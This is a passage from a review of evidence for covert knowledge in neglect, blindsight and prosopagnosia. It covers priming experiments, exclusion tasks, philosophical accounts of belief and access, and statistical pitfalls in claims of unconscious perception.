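McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues (1993) tested whether a neglected picture could affect how quickly patients recognised a word related to it. They flashed a picture on one side and a scrambled pattern on the other, then showed a string of letters in the centre and asked whether it was a real word. Patients answered faster when the word was related in meaning to the picture, even when the picture had been on the neglected side. This priming was about as large as in healthy people. Yet when shown two pictures, the patients could not say which one had just appeared on the neglected side.

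The review *Studies on semantic priming effects in right hemisphere stroke* describes how Làdavas and colleagues (1993) used words as primes with one 63-year-old patient. A word appeared on the left for a fifth of a second, and then the patient decided whether a string of letters on the right was a word. The patient was faster when the two words were related, such as "dog" and "cat", than when they were unrelated.

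Farah's objection to the comparison test does not cover these results, because knowing that something is long or round would not by itself help anyone read the word "cat". But a vague idea of the object might. If a patient's brain registered only "furry animal", that would speed up the reading of many animal words but would not be enough to choose between two pictures of animals. Choosing correctly may also require keeping the picture in mind while looking at the options, which priming does not. Esterman and colleagues point out that even small differences in timing or layout between the two tests can affect patients' scores.

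### Numbers

Numbers allow a more exact test of meaning, because everybody agrees on what they mean and because "4" and "four" look nothing alike. In *Semantic processing of neglected numbers* (2008), Sackur, Naccache and colleagues asked four women with left neglect to say whether a number in the centre of the screen was larger or smaller than five. Just before each central number, another number appeared for a fifth of a second on the left or right, with a meaningless pattern on the other side. The numbers were 1, 4, 6 and 9, written as digits or as French words.

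The women answered 68 milliseconds faster when the two numbers fell on the same side of five, as with "1" and "QUATRE", than when they did not, as with "1" and "9". The effect did not depend on whether the two numbers were written in the same way. The same four numbers served as both primes and targets, so the effect could have come from the women learning to press a particular key for each shape. But it was already present in the first 32 trials, which gave them little time to learn this.

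But the 68 milliseconds is an average over both sides. Sackur and colleagues infer that left-hand numbers had an effect because the two sides did not differ reliably. With four patients, only a large difference would have been reliable, and the effect did look stronger on the right. The most specific evidence comes from one woman, SA. When a left-hand number and the target were both above or both below five and were written differently, she was 122 milliseconds faster if they were the same number. This difference just missed statistical significance.

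The researchers checked awareness in three ways:

- After the experiment, they asked the women what they had seen. None reported a number on the left.
- They repeated the display and asked each woman whether she had seen one number or two. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.12 for numbers on the left and 2.36 for those on the right. With an unbiased cut-off, the lower figure means about 71% correct, well above chance.
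- SA then judged whether the flashed number itself was larger or smaller than five. Her d′ was 0 on the left and 2.3 on the right.

The women had therefore detected left-hand numbers fairly well in the second check while denying that they had seen any. Sackur and colleagues answer that this resembles blindsight, and that Vuilleumier and Rafal (1999) had already found that neglect patients can count items they cannot locate or identify. They may be right, but they assume that the correct answers were unconscious, which the check was supposed to establish. On Phillips's account of blindsight, the same scores would mean that the women saw the numbers faintly but did not call it seeing.

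SA's third check is better because she did the same task as in the main experiment, this time on the flashed number. But it had only 64 trials, with the number on the left in about half of them. Someone whose true accuracy was 60% would score 50% or less on 32 trials about one time in six. SA also said she sometimes saw words on the right, on top of the meaningless pattern, which appeared there only when the number was on the left. She said these were not number words, and the pattern was made of scrambled letters, so she may have been reading the pattern. She may also have seen some left-hand words in the wrong place.

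If unnoticed items have a different kind of effect from noticed ones, faint awareness is a less natural explanation, since it should produce a weaker version of the ordinary effect. This kind of evidence does not require showing that awareness was zero. In a study by Rusconi and colleagues (2006), described by Sackur and colleagues, a patient saw a pair of digits on one side and then judged whether a number was odd or even. When the digits multiplied to give the number, as 2 and 5 give 10, a pair on the right slowed the patient down, as it does healthy people, but a pair on the left made the patient faster. Rusconi and colleagues concluded that the brain multiplies the digits automatically and suppresses the product only if the person is aware of the digits. The result comes from a single patient.

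### Naming the picture when told not to

Esterman and colleagues applied the same reasoning to ten patients with neglect and fourteen healthy people. They flashed a picture on one side for a fifth of a second, then showed the first two letters of its name. In one session participants had to complete the letters with the picture's name, and in the other they had to give any object name except the picture's. A person who consciously saw a tree would avoid "tree" in the second session, but an unconscious trace could bring the word to mind without the person knowing to avoid it.

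| Group and side of picture | Gave the picture's name when told to | Gave it when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, left | 32% | 19% |
| Patients, right | 75% | 16% |
| Healthy people, left | 91% | 5% |
| Healthy people, right | 88% | 8% |

Participants happened to give these pictures' names 7 to 10% of the time when there was no picture to name. The patients gave the forbidden name of a left-hand picture reliably more often than that.

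The method turns these figures into two estimates. Let A be the chance that the person sees the picture with awareness, and U the chance that it has an unconscious effect. A person told to use the name succeeds through either, and a person told to avoid it gives it only if the picture has an unconscious effect and no awareness stops them:

told to use = A + U(1 − A)

told to avoid = U(1 − A)

A is the first minus the second. For the patients' left side, A = 0.319 − 0.194 = 0.125, and U = 0.194 ÷ (1 − 0.125) = 0.22. On their right side, A was 0.59 and U was 0.39. The healthy people had a U of 0.34 on the left and 0.40 on the right.

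Esterman and colleagues conclude that the patients had no awareness of the left-hand pictures and that their unconscious perception was reduced but still present. The first conclusion is too strong. The patients varied so much that their true average A could be as high as about 0.36. The method also assumes that anyone who sees a picture will manage to avoid its name. The patients gave the forbidden name for 16% of pictures on their good side, twice the rate of the healthy people, so some of them may have had trouble following the instruction. If so, some of the names counted as unconscious came from pictures that the patients had seen.

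The reduced U is harder to dismiss, and it conflicts with the earlier reports of normal priming. Esterman and colleagues suggest that a few features may be enough to prime related words, but that naming an object requires combining the features. In their earlier experiment, patients were as good as healthy people at finding an item on the left by a single feature, but worse at finding one by a combination of features. On this explanation, an unnoticed picture activates a broad range of related knowledge without the brain identifying the object. This is close to the second view of covert face recognition, in which some of the information remains.

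### Signals in the visual cortex

Brain imaging can show how far the brain processes an unnoticed item. Rees and colleagues (2000) scanned a patient with extinction after damage to the right parietal lobe. Items on the left that he failed to report still activated his primary visual cortex and nearby visual areas. Vuilleumier and colleagues (2001) showed another such patient faces and shapes. Faces on the left that the patient missed still activated the primary visual cortex and part of the temporal lobe, and produced the N170, the brain wave typical of faces. When the patient did notice the faces, activity was greater in the visual areas and fusiform gyri, and visual areas were more closely coupled with parietal and frontal areas.

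The coupling fits the first view and the global workspace theory, according to which awareness depends on a connection between visual areas and the rest of the brain. The greater activity in the visual areas fits the second view, since the patient may have needed a stronger signal to notice the face.

Signals from the left may be weaker than they seem on a scan. In *Early sensory processing in right hemispheric stroke patients with and without extinction*, de Haan, Stoll and Karnath (2015) flashed an arrow on the left or right for 14 milliseconds, masked it, and had participants name the direction of a second arrow in the centre. In healthy people, a masked arrow on either side sped up the response if both arrows pointed the same way and slowed it if they didn't. In 15 stroke patients, none of whom had neglect, a masked arrow on the right had this effect, but one on the left had no reliable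 effect, both in the five patients with extinction and in the ten without it. Damage to the right hemisphere thus seems to weaken signals from the left in general, and a weak signal is not enough by itself to cause extinction.

Balconi and Sozzi (2014), in *Discriminate visual neglect from hemianopia by semantic priming effect*, compared neglect with blindness in a single 72-year-old patient. A recent stroke in the right hemisphere had caused neglect of the left side, and an old injury to the left occipital lobe had caused blindness in the right half of the visual field. The patient did a categorisation task in which a word appeared beforehand on one side or the other. According to Howard's summary, the words affected the patient's responses when they appeared on the neglected side but not on the blind side.

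This is what one would expect if neglect spares the processing of meaning and damage to the visual cortex prevents it. But Sozzi, Balconi and colleagues, in *Eye movements and semantic priming analysis for a differential diagnosis*, also recorded where the patient looked. The eyes never moved towards words on the blind side, while attention still turned automatically towards the neglected side. The patient may therefore have looked at some of the neglected words and seen them. The lack of priming in one blind field is also weak evidence about blindsight, because only a minority of patients with such damage have it.

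### Making the left side reportable

In neglect and extinction, unlike in prosopagnosia and blindsight, a change in the surroundings can make the missed item fully reportable. A patient with extinction can report the left-hand item once the right-hand one is gone, which is why the item counts as preconscious in global workspace theory. PV named faces for a short time when they came in groups, and GY reported more flashes when he knew where to expect them, but neither regained normal perception.

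*Unconscious mental imagery* describes a demonstration in which a patient told to cross out the lines on a sheet crosses out only those on the right. If told to erase them instead, the patient gradually clears the right side and then erases the lines on the left as well, presumably because erased lines don't keep drawing attention to the right as crossed-out lines do.

The left-hand item can also attract attention by itself. Shomstein and colleagues list experiments in which patients took in the left-hand item when it grouped with the right-hand one because the two shared a colour, lined up, or made up a single figure. *Parietal neglect and visual awareness* contrasts neglect with blindsight, since the loss of awareness in neglect is not tied to a fixed part of the retina, and how the brain divides a scene into objects affects what the patient notices.

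*Seeing without a Scene* adds that patients miss meaningful things on the left less often than meaningless ones, and are less likely to miss something with emotional force, such as a spider. This may be the best evidence that the brain processes unnoticed items deeply, because it doesn't require proof that a patient was unaware. If a spider is more likely than a neutral object to reach awareness, the brain must have distinguished the two before the patient noticed either. But it need not have done so by meaning, since a spider has an unusual outline that the visual system might favour.

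It is less clear that attention brings the *covert* information into awareness. If an examiner points to the left while the burning house is still on the table, the patient can look at it again, and her report may come from that second look. To find out whether the earlier, unnoticed information could become conscious, the examiner would have to remove the drawing before directing her attention to where the flames had been.

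Getting a patient to attend to the left is also harder than it sounds. *Unconscious knowledge* mentions that patients find the word "neglect" annoying, because for them there is no left side of space. Bisiach and Rusconi had their four patients trace the outlines of the drawings with a finger. Even when the finger crossed the changed detail or followed its edge, the patient usually still could not find the difference. Bisiach and Rusconi thought the theories of the time could not easily explain this. If neglect were only a failure to direct attention to the left, guiding the patient's finger to the spot should have been enough.

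## What covert knowledge lets a person do, and whether it is knowledge

The woman who preferred the house without flames had taken in something about the fire, but she chose only because Marshall and Halligan made her choose. Other patients also usually need someone to tell them to guess before they can use covert information in a deliberate choice, although it affects things they do not choose, such as how fast they read a name or how much they sweat. A man with blindsight can point to a light when an examiner presses him, but if he is thirsty he does not reach for a glass of water on his blind side.

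### TN's walk down the corridor

One patient, TN, seems to be an exception. He was 52 when two strokes, 36 days apart, destroyed the visual cortex on the left side of his brain and then on the right, so he had no sighted half-field to help him. According to *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*, he reported none of the lights that researchers flashed at 64 positions on a screen.

In *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues describe how TN walked down a long corridor and steered around all the obstacles they had placed in it. National Geographic's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly with no visual awareness* lists the obstacles as bins, boxes and tripods. It adds that in another test he made no mistakes in telling whether a metre-long rod on a wall was horizontal, vertical or diagonal.

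The rod test was an ordinary direct test, but during the walk nobody asked TN where anything was. For this reason, *Unconscious knowledge* describes the walk as more interesting than correct guessing, and it attributes "cognitive autonomy" to patients who avoid obstacles.

He could in principle have used echoes from the obstacles. CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly* says the researchers could not rule this out but thought it very unlikely, because the experiment was silent.

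TN's autonomy also has limits. The researchers arranged the walk, and TN only steered. *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction* reports that in everyday life he behaves like a blind person, using a stick to find obstacles and needing someone to guide him. If he could plan with the information that guided him down the corridor, he would need the stick and the guide less. De Gelder describes this kind of vision as being for "orienting and doing in the world, rather than for understanding".

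### Saying where the stripes were not

When TN walks around a box or GY points to a light, the information pushes him towards the right response. To test whether a patient *controls* the information, an experimenter can use an exclusion task, in which the patient must resist that push to respond correctly. Esterman and colleagues, for example, told neglect patients to complete a word with anything except the name of the picture.

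Persaud and Cowey gave GY an exclusion task in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008). Stripes appeared in an upper or a lower quarter of his visual field, and he had to name the opposite location. He managed this on his sighted side. On his blind side he tended to name the stripes' actual location, and he made this mistake more often when their contrast was higher.

Suppose that GY is right 80 times in 100 when asked where the stripes are, and is then asked to name the opposite location. If he can use the information as he likes, he can work out the real location and say the opposite, so he will name the real location only about 20 times in 100. If he has no information, he will name it about 50 times. But if the information only biases him towards the real location, he will name it more than 50 times, and more often still when the stripes have higher contrast.

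GY did not have to say whether he saw anything, so a strict criterion for "seeing" cannot explain his mistakes. Faint vision alone does not explain them either, because someone who sees the stripes faintly should follow the instruction better as the stripes become clearer.

A defender of Phillips's view could reply that people also make such mistakes with things they plainly see. Healthy volunteers told to look away from a sudden light sometimes look at it first. GY has also spent years answering the question "where is it?" about his blind side, so the habitual answer may come too quickly for a faint experience to stop it. This could explain some of his mistakes, but to explain why he made more of them at higher contrast, the defender has to assume that contrast strengthened the habit more than it strengthened the experience.

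GY could have done better by silently guessing where the stripes were and then saying the opposite. He knows that his guesses are usually right, but he did not use them this way often enough to avoid the mistakes.

### A patient who prompts himself

In 1995 Ned Block imagined a patient he called a superblindsighter. The patient begins with ordinary blindsight and learns to guess without waiting for an examiner to prompt him. In time, the knowledge that there is an X on his blind side simply comes to him, much as the answer to a problem can come to someone who has stopped thinking about it. He can mention the X, reason about it and act on it. But he says that knowing about this X is quite unlike seeing an X on his good side, because no visual experience comes with it.

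Block used the example to separate two meanings of "conscious". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with seeing red or feeling pain. It is access-conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. The superblindsighter has access to the X without any experience of it. Block does not count an ordinary blindsight patient's guesses as access, though he says this is partly a choice about how to use the word.

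Block criticizes a common argument about the purpose of experience. Blindsight patients have no experience of things on their blind side and do not use the information they have about them, so the argument concludes that experience must be what makes information usable. But the patients also lack access to this information, which is enough to explain why they don't reach for a glass on their blind side. Block accepts that they may lack access because they lack experience, but he objects that the argument assumes this without giving a reason.

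The distinction between experience and access makes sense even if no real patient is a superblindsighter, but that doesn't settle whether the two can really separate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the example is persuasive only because the patient knows so little. If the patient could also report the typeface and colour of words on his blind side, Dennett argued, nobody should believe his claim that he was only guessing and had no conscious experience of them. On this view, experience and access differ largely in how much information the person has and how readily it comes.

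In *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, Brogaard and Gatzia argue that real patients have much less access to visual information than Block's imaginary one. In people with normal vision, categorising what they see goes together with storing it in visual working memory, where it is directly available for decisions and reports. Patients with blindsight can access the categorised information only when someone makes them choose.

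### Combining it with other beliefs

Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a hidden state counts as belief or knowledge. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) called states subdoxastic if they help to produce a person's beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. For instance, the brain compares the slightly different images in the two eyes to judge depth. A person looking at a suitable pair of dot patterns believes that some dots are nearer than others, but is unaware that the two patterns differ.

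Stich thought that beliefs differ from such states in two ways. Normal adults can become conscious of what they believe and can report it. Beliefs are also inferentially integrated, so almost any belief can help lead to any other, given suitable further beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining can conclude that the match is off, that the washing is wet or that the forecast was wrong.

One of Stich's examples closely resembles the burning house. The psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why. Something in their brains had registered the pupils, and some of the men might have noticed the difference if Hess had pointed it out. Stich thought that even then they would be forming a new belief, whereas a question about their mother's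 maiden name would bring out a belief they already had.

In 1981 Gareth Evans made a similar point about action. He held that a belief can serve many different projects, and that what a person does with it depends on his other beliefs and aims. An animal that has been sick after eating a certain food may then avoid it. A man who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but he can also warn his family, feed the food to an enemy or use it to kill himself.

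The exclusion task applies both ideas to blindsight. If GY believed that the stripes were at the top, he could combine this with his instructions and answer "bottom". His tendency to answer "top" suggests that the information leads to one response and does not combine with his instructions, so by Stich's and Evans's standards it is not a belief.

The verdict is less clear than it looks, because GY can use information from his blind side to press a key, follow a target with his hand or match a movement to one on his good side. These are more than one project, though each is a way of reporting or tracking the stimulus. Stich also accepts that people fail to draw many of the conclusions their beliefs support, so a single failure is weak evidence, and a patient's failure at many kinds of inference would be stronger evidence.

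Stich's other mark of belief, conscious access, gives different results depending on why the patient lacks it. Stich would be willing to call an inaccessible state a belief if some mechanism were actively blocking access, as psychoanalysts suppose happens with unconscious beliefs. If PH's recognition is intact but a broken link keeps it from consciousness, he might therefore count as believing that the face is Charles's. The case for this is weak, because a broken link does not actively block access. If his knowledge of faces is itself damaged, the argument does not apply to him.

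A person can also have access without integration. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later online essay with the same title as Stich's paper, describes someone who consciously judges that a certain principle of grammar is true and believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The superblindsighter would have both access and integration.

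### One cause or several

A state that is not a belief may still represent something. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, enough to make 100 sentences. Two speakers understand all 100, but one learned each sentence separately and the other learned the 20 words and how to combine them. They behave alike, so Evans and, later, Martin Davies looked for the difference in the causes of their behaviour.

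The second speaker relies on a single state to understand all ten sentences that contain a given name. If an injury destroyed that state, she would stop understanding all ten. If she learned that the name referred to somebody else, her understanding of all ten would change. The first speaker's understanding of each sentence could change or disappear without affecting the others. Davies proposed that a person has tacit knowledge of a fact if one state is the common cause of the whole pattern of behaviour that the fact would explain.

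In prosopagnosia, the relevant pattern is the set of covert responses to one person's face. PH, for example, showed such responses in matching, learning and sorting tasks. The person unit in Burton's program could be their common cause. The pattern of activity that represents a person in Farah's network could also be their common cause, if it produced all of them.

Familiar faces affected FE's skin responses but produced no priming. This counts against a single cause in his case, because whatever produced the skin responses was apparently not enough to produce priming.

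It is an open question whether a single state produces all of PH's covert effects that depend on occupation. A researcher could teach a patient like him that one celebrity has a new occupation, then test that celebrity's face in several covert tasks. If one state is responsible, all these effects should change together. If they changed one by one, the patient would be more like the speaker who learned 100 separate sentences.

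Davies's condition does not require awareness or reasoning. A speaker can meet it without being able to state any rule of her language, so a patient who met it would have a representation of the person but might have no belief about him.

### Which part of the fact is missing

Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner (1999) divided a known fact into parts and asked which of them a person represents explicitly. Suppose a woman knows that the word on her left is "cat". A complete representation would include the property (being the word "cat"), the item on the left that has it, and the link between them. It would also include the fact that this is really so, that she knows it rather than guesses it, and that she is the one who knows it. For Dienes and Perner, a part is explicit if some internal state has the function of indicating it. The other parts can remain implicit, as calling a man a bachelor conveys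 that he is unmarried without saying so.

This explains why a neglected word can affect a patient who cannot report it. The neglected word "cat" can make "dog" easier to read if the brain activates only the property "cat", without representing that the word was on the left or that there was a word at all. The patient needs the link between the property and the place to answer "what was on the left?"

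The women Sackur and colleagues tested show how such a link might be missing. They often detected that something was on the left, and the priming results suggest that their brains also registered which number it was. Yet one of them, SA, could not judge its size when asked. Her brain may have represented both "something on the left" and "four" without representing that the thing on the left was a four. This is only a possible reading, because the experiment was small and the evidence for priming on the left was thin.

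Dienes and Perner's scheme also replaces the question of whether a patient knows a fact with the question of how much of the fact the patient represents. GY, unlike SA, can connect a property with a place well enough to answer questions about it. If he perceives without awareness, what he lacks is a representation of himself as *seeing* the thing, which is close to what higher-order theorists say.

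### Being right while sure of guessing

Stich and Evans asked whether a covert state is a belief. In 1966 Colin Radford argued that a person can know something without being sure of it, and even while he thinks he is guessing. His example was a French-speaking Canadian who says he has never learned any English history. When a friend asks him for some dates, he gives the right year for the death of Elizabeth I but thinks he is guessing. It turns out that he learned it at school and has since forgotten learning it. Radford held that he knew the date all along.

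The example resembles blindsight. GY also says that he is guessing but answers correctly, and he is right because his answers depend on the thing he is asked about. He was nearly always right about Kentridge's discs, even when he reported no awareness of them. If reliable answers that depend on the facts were enough for knowledge, he would know where the discs were.

Philosophers who disagree with Radford say that knowledge requires belief, or a reason for confidence that the person can recognise as one. They can add that the pupil weakly believes the date, since it is the one that comes to mind. GY's answers may be less like the pupil's, because he tended to give the real location even when he was trying to give the other location.

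Suppose GY reasoned as follows: "'Top' is the answer that comes to me, and my guesses about such things are nearly always right, so the stripes are probably at the top." He would then have ordinary knowledge, inferred from his own guess, and could use it for any purpose, including saying the opposite. He would rather resemble Block's superblindsighter, except that he would have to infer what the superblindsighter simply knows. The exclusion results suggest that GY did not reason this way, at least not reliably. One possible reason, from the betting experiment, is that he seemed not to know which of his guesses to trust.

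### The person or a part of the brain

Some of these disputes disappear if the hidden state does not belong to the person. Phillips and Block debate this question for perception. Both start from the philosopher Tyler Burge's view that a perception must represent the world objectively and must belong to the individual, not merely to some system in the individual's brain.

Objectivity depends on perceptual constancies, such as the ability to see a colour as the same in different lights. Phillips doubts that blindsight meets this condition. He cites DB, who seems to lack colour constancy in his blind field, and Azzopardi and Hock (2011), who found that GY detected movement only as a changing pattern of light, with no sign that he detected a change in an object's position or shape.

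The second condition matters more for priming. Norman and colleagues (2014) briefly showed healthy people a coloured patch, then asked them to name the colour of another. They changed the illumination between patches, so the two could match in surface colour or in the light they reflected, but not in both. People answered about 25 milliseconds faster when the surface colours matched, even when they could not detect the first patch. Phillips grants that this is arguably good evidence of an objective representation outside awareness. But he thinks the representation may only have made the visual system process the second colour more easily, and that the *person* could not use it. The same objection applies to neglected words and unrecognised faces that speed up a response.

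Phillips usually credits a state to the person because it is available to "central agency", meaning the person's coordinated control of what he does. Block answers that a state can also reflect what the person values or understands. His main example is an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2006). They showed a picture of a nude to one eye, kept it out of awareness by showing a rapidly changing pattern to the other eye, and then measured where attention had gone. Pictures of naked men usually repelled heterosexual men's attention but not heterosexual women's.

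Phillips replies that pupils also respond to such pictures according to a person's sexual preferences, and that nobody would call a change in pupil size something the person does. Block cites evidence that pupils respond to attention and imagery as well as light, so their response is not a simple reflex. He admits he knows of no other experiment in which personal preferences appear so strongly in unconscious perception.

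FE's skin responses to familiar faces raise the same question. They were larger for people he felt more warmly about, so they reflected his own values, which by Block's reasoning is a reason to credit them to FE. On Phillips's view, they are still responses of the autonomic nervous system. FE's success in picking out relatives as possible acquaintances is better evidence that he himself could use the information, though he did so only when asked.

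Despite their disagreement, both philosophers accept unconscious representations, some of them objective, and neither treats central agency as strictly necessary for personal perception. Phillips claims instead that without it there is no positive reason to say that the person perceives. His argument therefore depends heavily on the notion of central agency, which Shepherd and Mylopoulos regard as underspecified and try to define more exactly in *Unconscious Perception and Central Coordinating Agency*.

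TN is a harder case for Phillips than an unseen patch. Walking down a corridor is something a whole person does, and Phillips's *Consciousness and Criterion* notes that Burge ties individual perception to functions of the whole individual, above all guiding action. The walk also seems to require some constancy, because the image of a box moves and grows as TN approaches it. But a simple response to expanding images might be enough to make him turn away, and an automatic system might steer while TN decides only to walk.

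To test this, a researcher could ask TN to use the information for a different purpose, such as touching each box or stopping just before it. If he could do so immediately and on request, it would be hard to say that only part of his brain had the information. Phillips might then conclude that TN had some conscious vision. He suggests in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered* that whatever makes a perception belong to the individual may also be enough to make it conscious. If that were true, evidence that a patient perceived something would always be evidence that the patient was aware of it.

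### Response, representation, use and ownership

The cases and tests support a distinction between four things that "covert knowledge" can mean.

A *response* is a reliable difference in behaviour or in the body, such as a larger skin response to some faces than to others. That difference may depend on liking, familiarity or something else about the pictures.

A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something in particular and explains effects in more than one task. PH's responses to faces are good evidence of representations, because the responses depended on who the people were and what they did for a living. Whether a single state caused all of these responses is a separate question.

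Information is *usable* when the person can act on it deliberately, even if only on request or for a limited purpose. GY's forced choices meet this definition. Comparing a response with its opposite can show how limited the use is.

A person *owns* a piece of knowledge when he can use it unprompted, together with his other beliefs, for his own purposes. The superblindsighter would own his knowledge of the X, and if Block is right, he would have no experience of it. TN acts unprompted, but his walk shows only that he can avoid obstacles. GY can answer many questions about his blind side, but only when asked.

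## What a test must show before knowledge is called implicit

Calling PH's knowledge of faces *covert* adds the claim that he was not aware of it, whether that knowledge counts as a response, a representation or something he owns. The usual evidence is a chance score on a direct test and an effect on an indirect one.

### Two assumptions about the direct test

The argument works only if the direct test is exhaustive, meaning that it detects all the conscious knowledge the person has. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024) divide this into two requirements in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*. The test must cover every kind of conscious information relevant to the task, above all the feature that causes the indirect effect. It must also register any change in that information, however small. No real test meets the second requirement, because people's answers are always noisy.

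Many researchers also assume that the direct test is exclusive, meaning that it detects only conscious knowledge. If unconscious information raises the scores, they will count it as conscious and overlook covert knowledge. A test that misses some conscious knowledge leads to the opposite error, because researchers will wrongly call that knowledge implicit. The interpretation of GY's case depends on which test is used to measure awareness. If researchers use forced choice, they have to say that GY is aware of things he denies seeing. Weiskrantz used the commentary keys instead.

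Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, argue that forced choice does not measure only conscious perception. In their experiment, masked items that volunteers rated as invisible affected the response to the next item only when that response was fast, whereas items they saw had an effect at all speeds. This suggests that the volunteers did not simply see the "invisible" items faintly and report them cautiously. But the difference could also arise if faint experiences fade sooner than clear ones.

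### Asking for the right information

In 1994 Shanks and St John reviewed claims that people learn without awareness, and set two requirements for a test of awareness. The test must be sensitive enough to detect the relevant conscious knowledge, and it must measure awareness of the information that guided the person's behaviour.

The burning house shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose a patient consciously notices only that one drawing has a jagged outline, and so picks the plainer one. If the examiner asks whether either house is on fire, she will truthfully say no. She is unaware of the fire but aware of the outline that guided her choice. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, cite experiments in which healthy people became aware of only part of an item, such as its colour but not its form. They argue that researchers who ignored partial awareness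 have probably overestimated how much people perceive unconsciously.

The direct question can also be too hard or too easy. Sackur and colleagues asked SA whether the flashed number was larger or smaller than five, the information that was supposed to cause the priming. If they had asked her to name the number, she might have failed even though she consciously knew it was large. If they had asked only whether a number had appeared, she might have passed without knowing anything about its size.

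### Comparing matched tests

Reingold and Merikle proposed in 1988 that researchers compare the direct and indirect tests instead of trying to prove that awareness is zero. The two tests should use the same displays and possible answers and differ only in the instructions. Both scores must also be on the same scale, such as d′.

This comparison needs a weaker assumption, that the direct test is at least as sensitive to conscious information as the indirect one. If only conscious information were involved, the indirect score could not exceed the direct score, so a higher indirect score means that something else contributed to it. The direct test need not measure only conscious information, because any unconscious contribution would raise the direct score and make the gap harder to find.

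Bauer's experiment comes close to this standard, because his patient's choices and skin responses concerned the same five names, and the skin responses were much more accurate. But it assumes that a deliberate choice is at least as sensitive to conscious feelings as sweating is. Sweating might be more sensitive to faint ones, although the patient had every reason to use any such feeling when choosing.

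### A clear effect that predicts almost nothing

In 2022 Meyen and colleagues described an error that comes from comparing the two tests without putting them on one scale. Suppose 20 people press a left or right key to match a visible arrow. A hidden arrow appears just before the visible one, pointing the same way on 100 trials and the opposite way on another 100. People respond 10 milliseconds faster when the arrows agree, and each person's times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds.

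Each person's average in each condition has a standard error of 100 ÷ √100 = 10 milliseconds, so the difference between the conditions has a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. Averaging over 20 people reduces this to 14 ÷ √20, or about 3.2, so the 10-millisecond effect is about three times its standard error. If everyone's true effect is the same size, chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

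Yet a single response time gives almost no information about the hidden arrow. Suppose that responses average 500 milliseconds when the hidden and visible arrows point in the same direction and 510 when they don't, and that someone who knows the visible arrow guesses "same direction" whenever a response takes less than 505. The cut-off is only 5 milliseconds, or 0.05 standard deviations, from each average, so the guess is right on 52% of trials.

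The researcher now gives each person a direct test of 40 trials, 800 in all. If people can consciously tell the direction 52% of the time, they will get about 416 right, compared with 400 by guessing. They need about 428 to beat chance by the usual standard, and will reach that only about one time in five. The other four times, the researcher will find clear priming and no sign of awareness, though both tests contain the same tiny amount of information. To have an 80% chance of detecting the awareness, the researcher would need about 250 direct trials per person.

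The example removes the evidence for a gap between priming and awareness, though it does not prove that such priming is conscious. Weak direct tests of awareness are common. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) cites a reanalysis of 12 studies that averaged 82 trials for the direct test and 335 for the indirect measure. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes an analysis of 67 experiments in which people found a target faster in displays that repeated. None of the experiments had found reliable awareness of the repetition. When Shanks and his co-workers combined the results, they found a small but reliable degree of awareness. On average, the tests had only about a 20% chance of detecting it.

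Several research groups have since put both tests on one scale without finding a larger indirect effect. Stockart and colleagues suggest that conscious processing may cause the priming, or that the conversion may make the indirect measure less sensitive. Sorting response times into "fast" and "slow", for instance, discards information. Schmidt and colleagues prefer to divide the difference between the average times by the spread of the response times, which gives a d′ of 0.1 in the example.

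The same check applies to PH. To show that he knew more than he could tell, a researcher would have to work out how often they could identify the famous face from his response times, and then show that his forced choices were correct less often.

### When one change moves the scores in opposite directions

Schmidt and Vorberg distinguished three kinds of dissociation in 2006. In a simple dissociation, the direct score is zero and the indirect score is not, which requires an exhaustive test. In a sensitivity dissociation, the indirect score is higher, as in Reingold and Merikle's comparison. In a double dissociation, one change to the experiment raises one score and lowers the other. (This differs from the double dissociation between Tranel and Damasio's patients, which compared two injuries.)

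The best examples of a double dissociation come from healthy people. In masking experiments like Lau and Passingham's, a longer delay between a shape and its mask can make the shape harder to identify over part of the range of delays, while steadily increasing its effect on the next response. If conscious information were the only cause, and more of it raised both scores, the two scores would have to rise and fall together. This argument holds even if people are partly aware of the shape and the scores are on different scales.

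Some psychologists reply that single-process models can also produce the pattern. This could happen if awareness works against the indirect effect, as Rusconi and colleagues suggested for the patient whose brain seemed to multiply unnoticed digits. Stockart and colleagues add that the method often needs many participants and has so far worked mainly for simple stimuli.

That makes it hard to use with patients. The closest case is DB, whose performance sometimes improved as his reports of awareness disappeared. However, a shift in his cut-off for reporting awareness could explain that.

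### Choosing the unaware people afterwards

When a group as a whole shows some awareness, researchers often pick out the people who scored at chance on the direct test and look for an indirect effect in them alone. Shanks objects that this produces apparent evidence of unconscious processing even when no such processing occurs, because of regression to the mean. People with an extreme score on one measure tend to be closer to average on another, because part of the extreme score was luck.

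Suppose that 100 people can all consciously identify a hidden arrow 55% of the time, and that all show the same priming. On a direct test of 40 trials, nearly a third of them will score 20 or less by chance. A researcher who classifies them as unaware will then find that they show as much priming as everyone else.

Shanks illustrates this with 200 simulated people whose awareness and priming scores had a modest correlation of 0.28. The average priming effect was 101, which could stand for milliseconds. Among people with an awareness score of zero or less, it was still 64. A formula gives the expected size of the drop:

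expected distance from the average on the second measure = correlation × distance from the average on the first

The quarter of people with the lowest awareness were about 1.3 standard deviations below average. The correlation between awareness and priming was 0.28, so their priming should be 0.28 × 1.3 = 0.36 standard deviations below average. In the simulation it was 0.34 below. Noisy tests will produce a weak correlation like this, which makes the "unaware" people look almost normal on priming.

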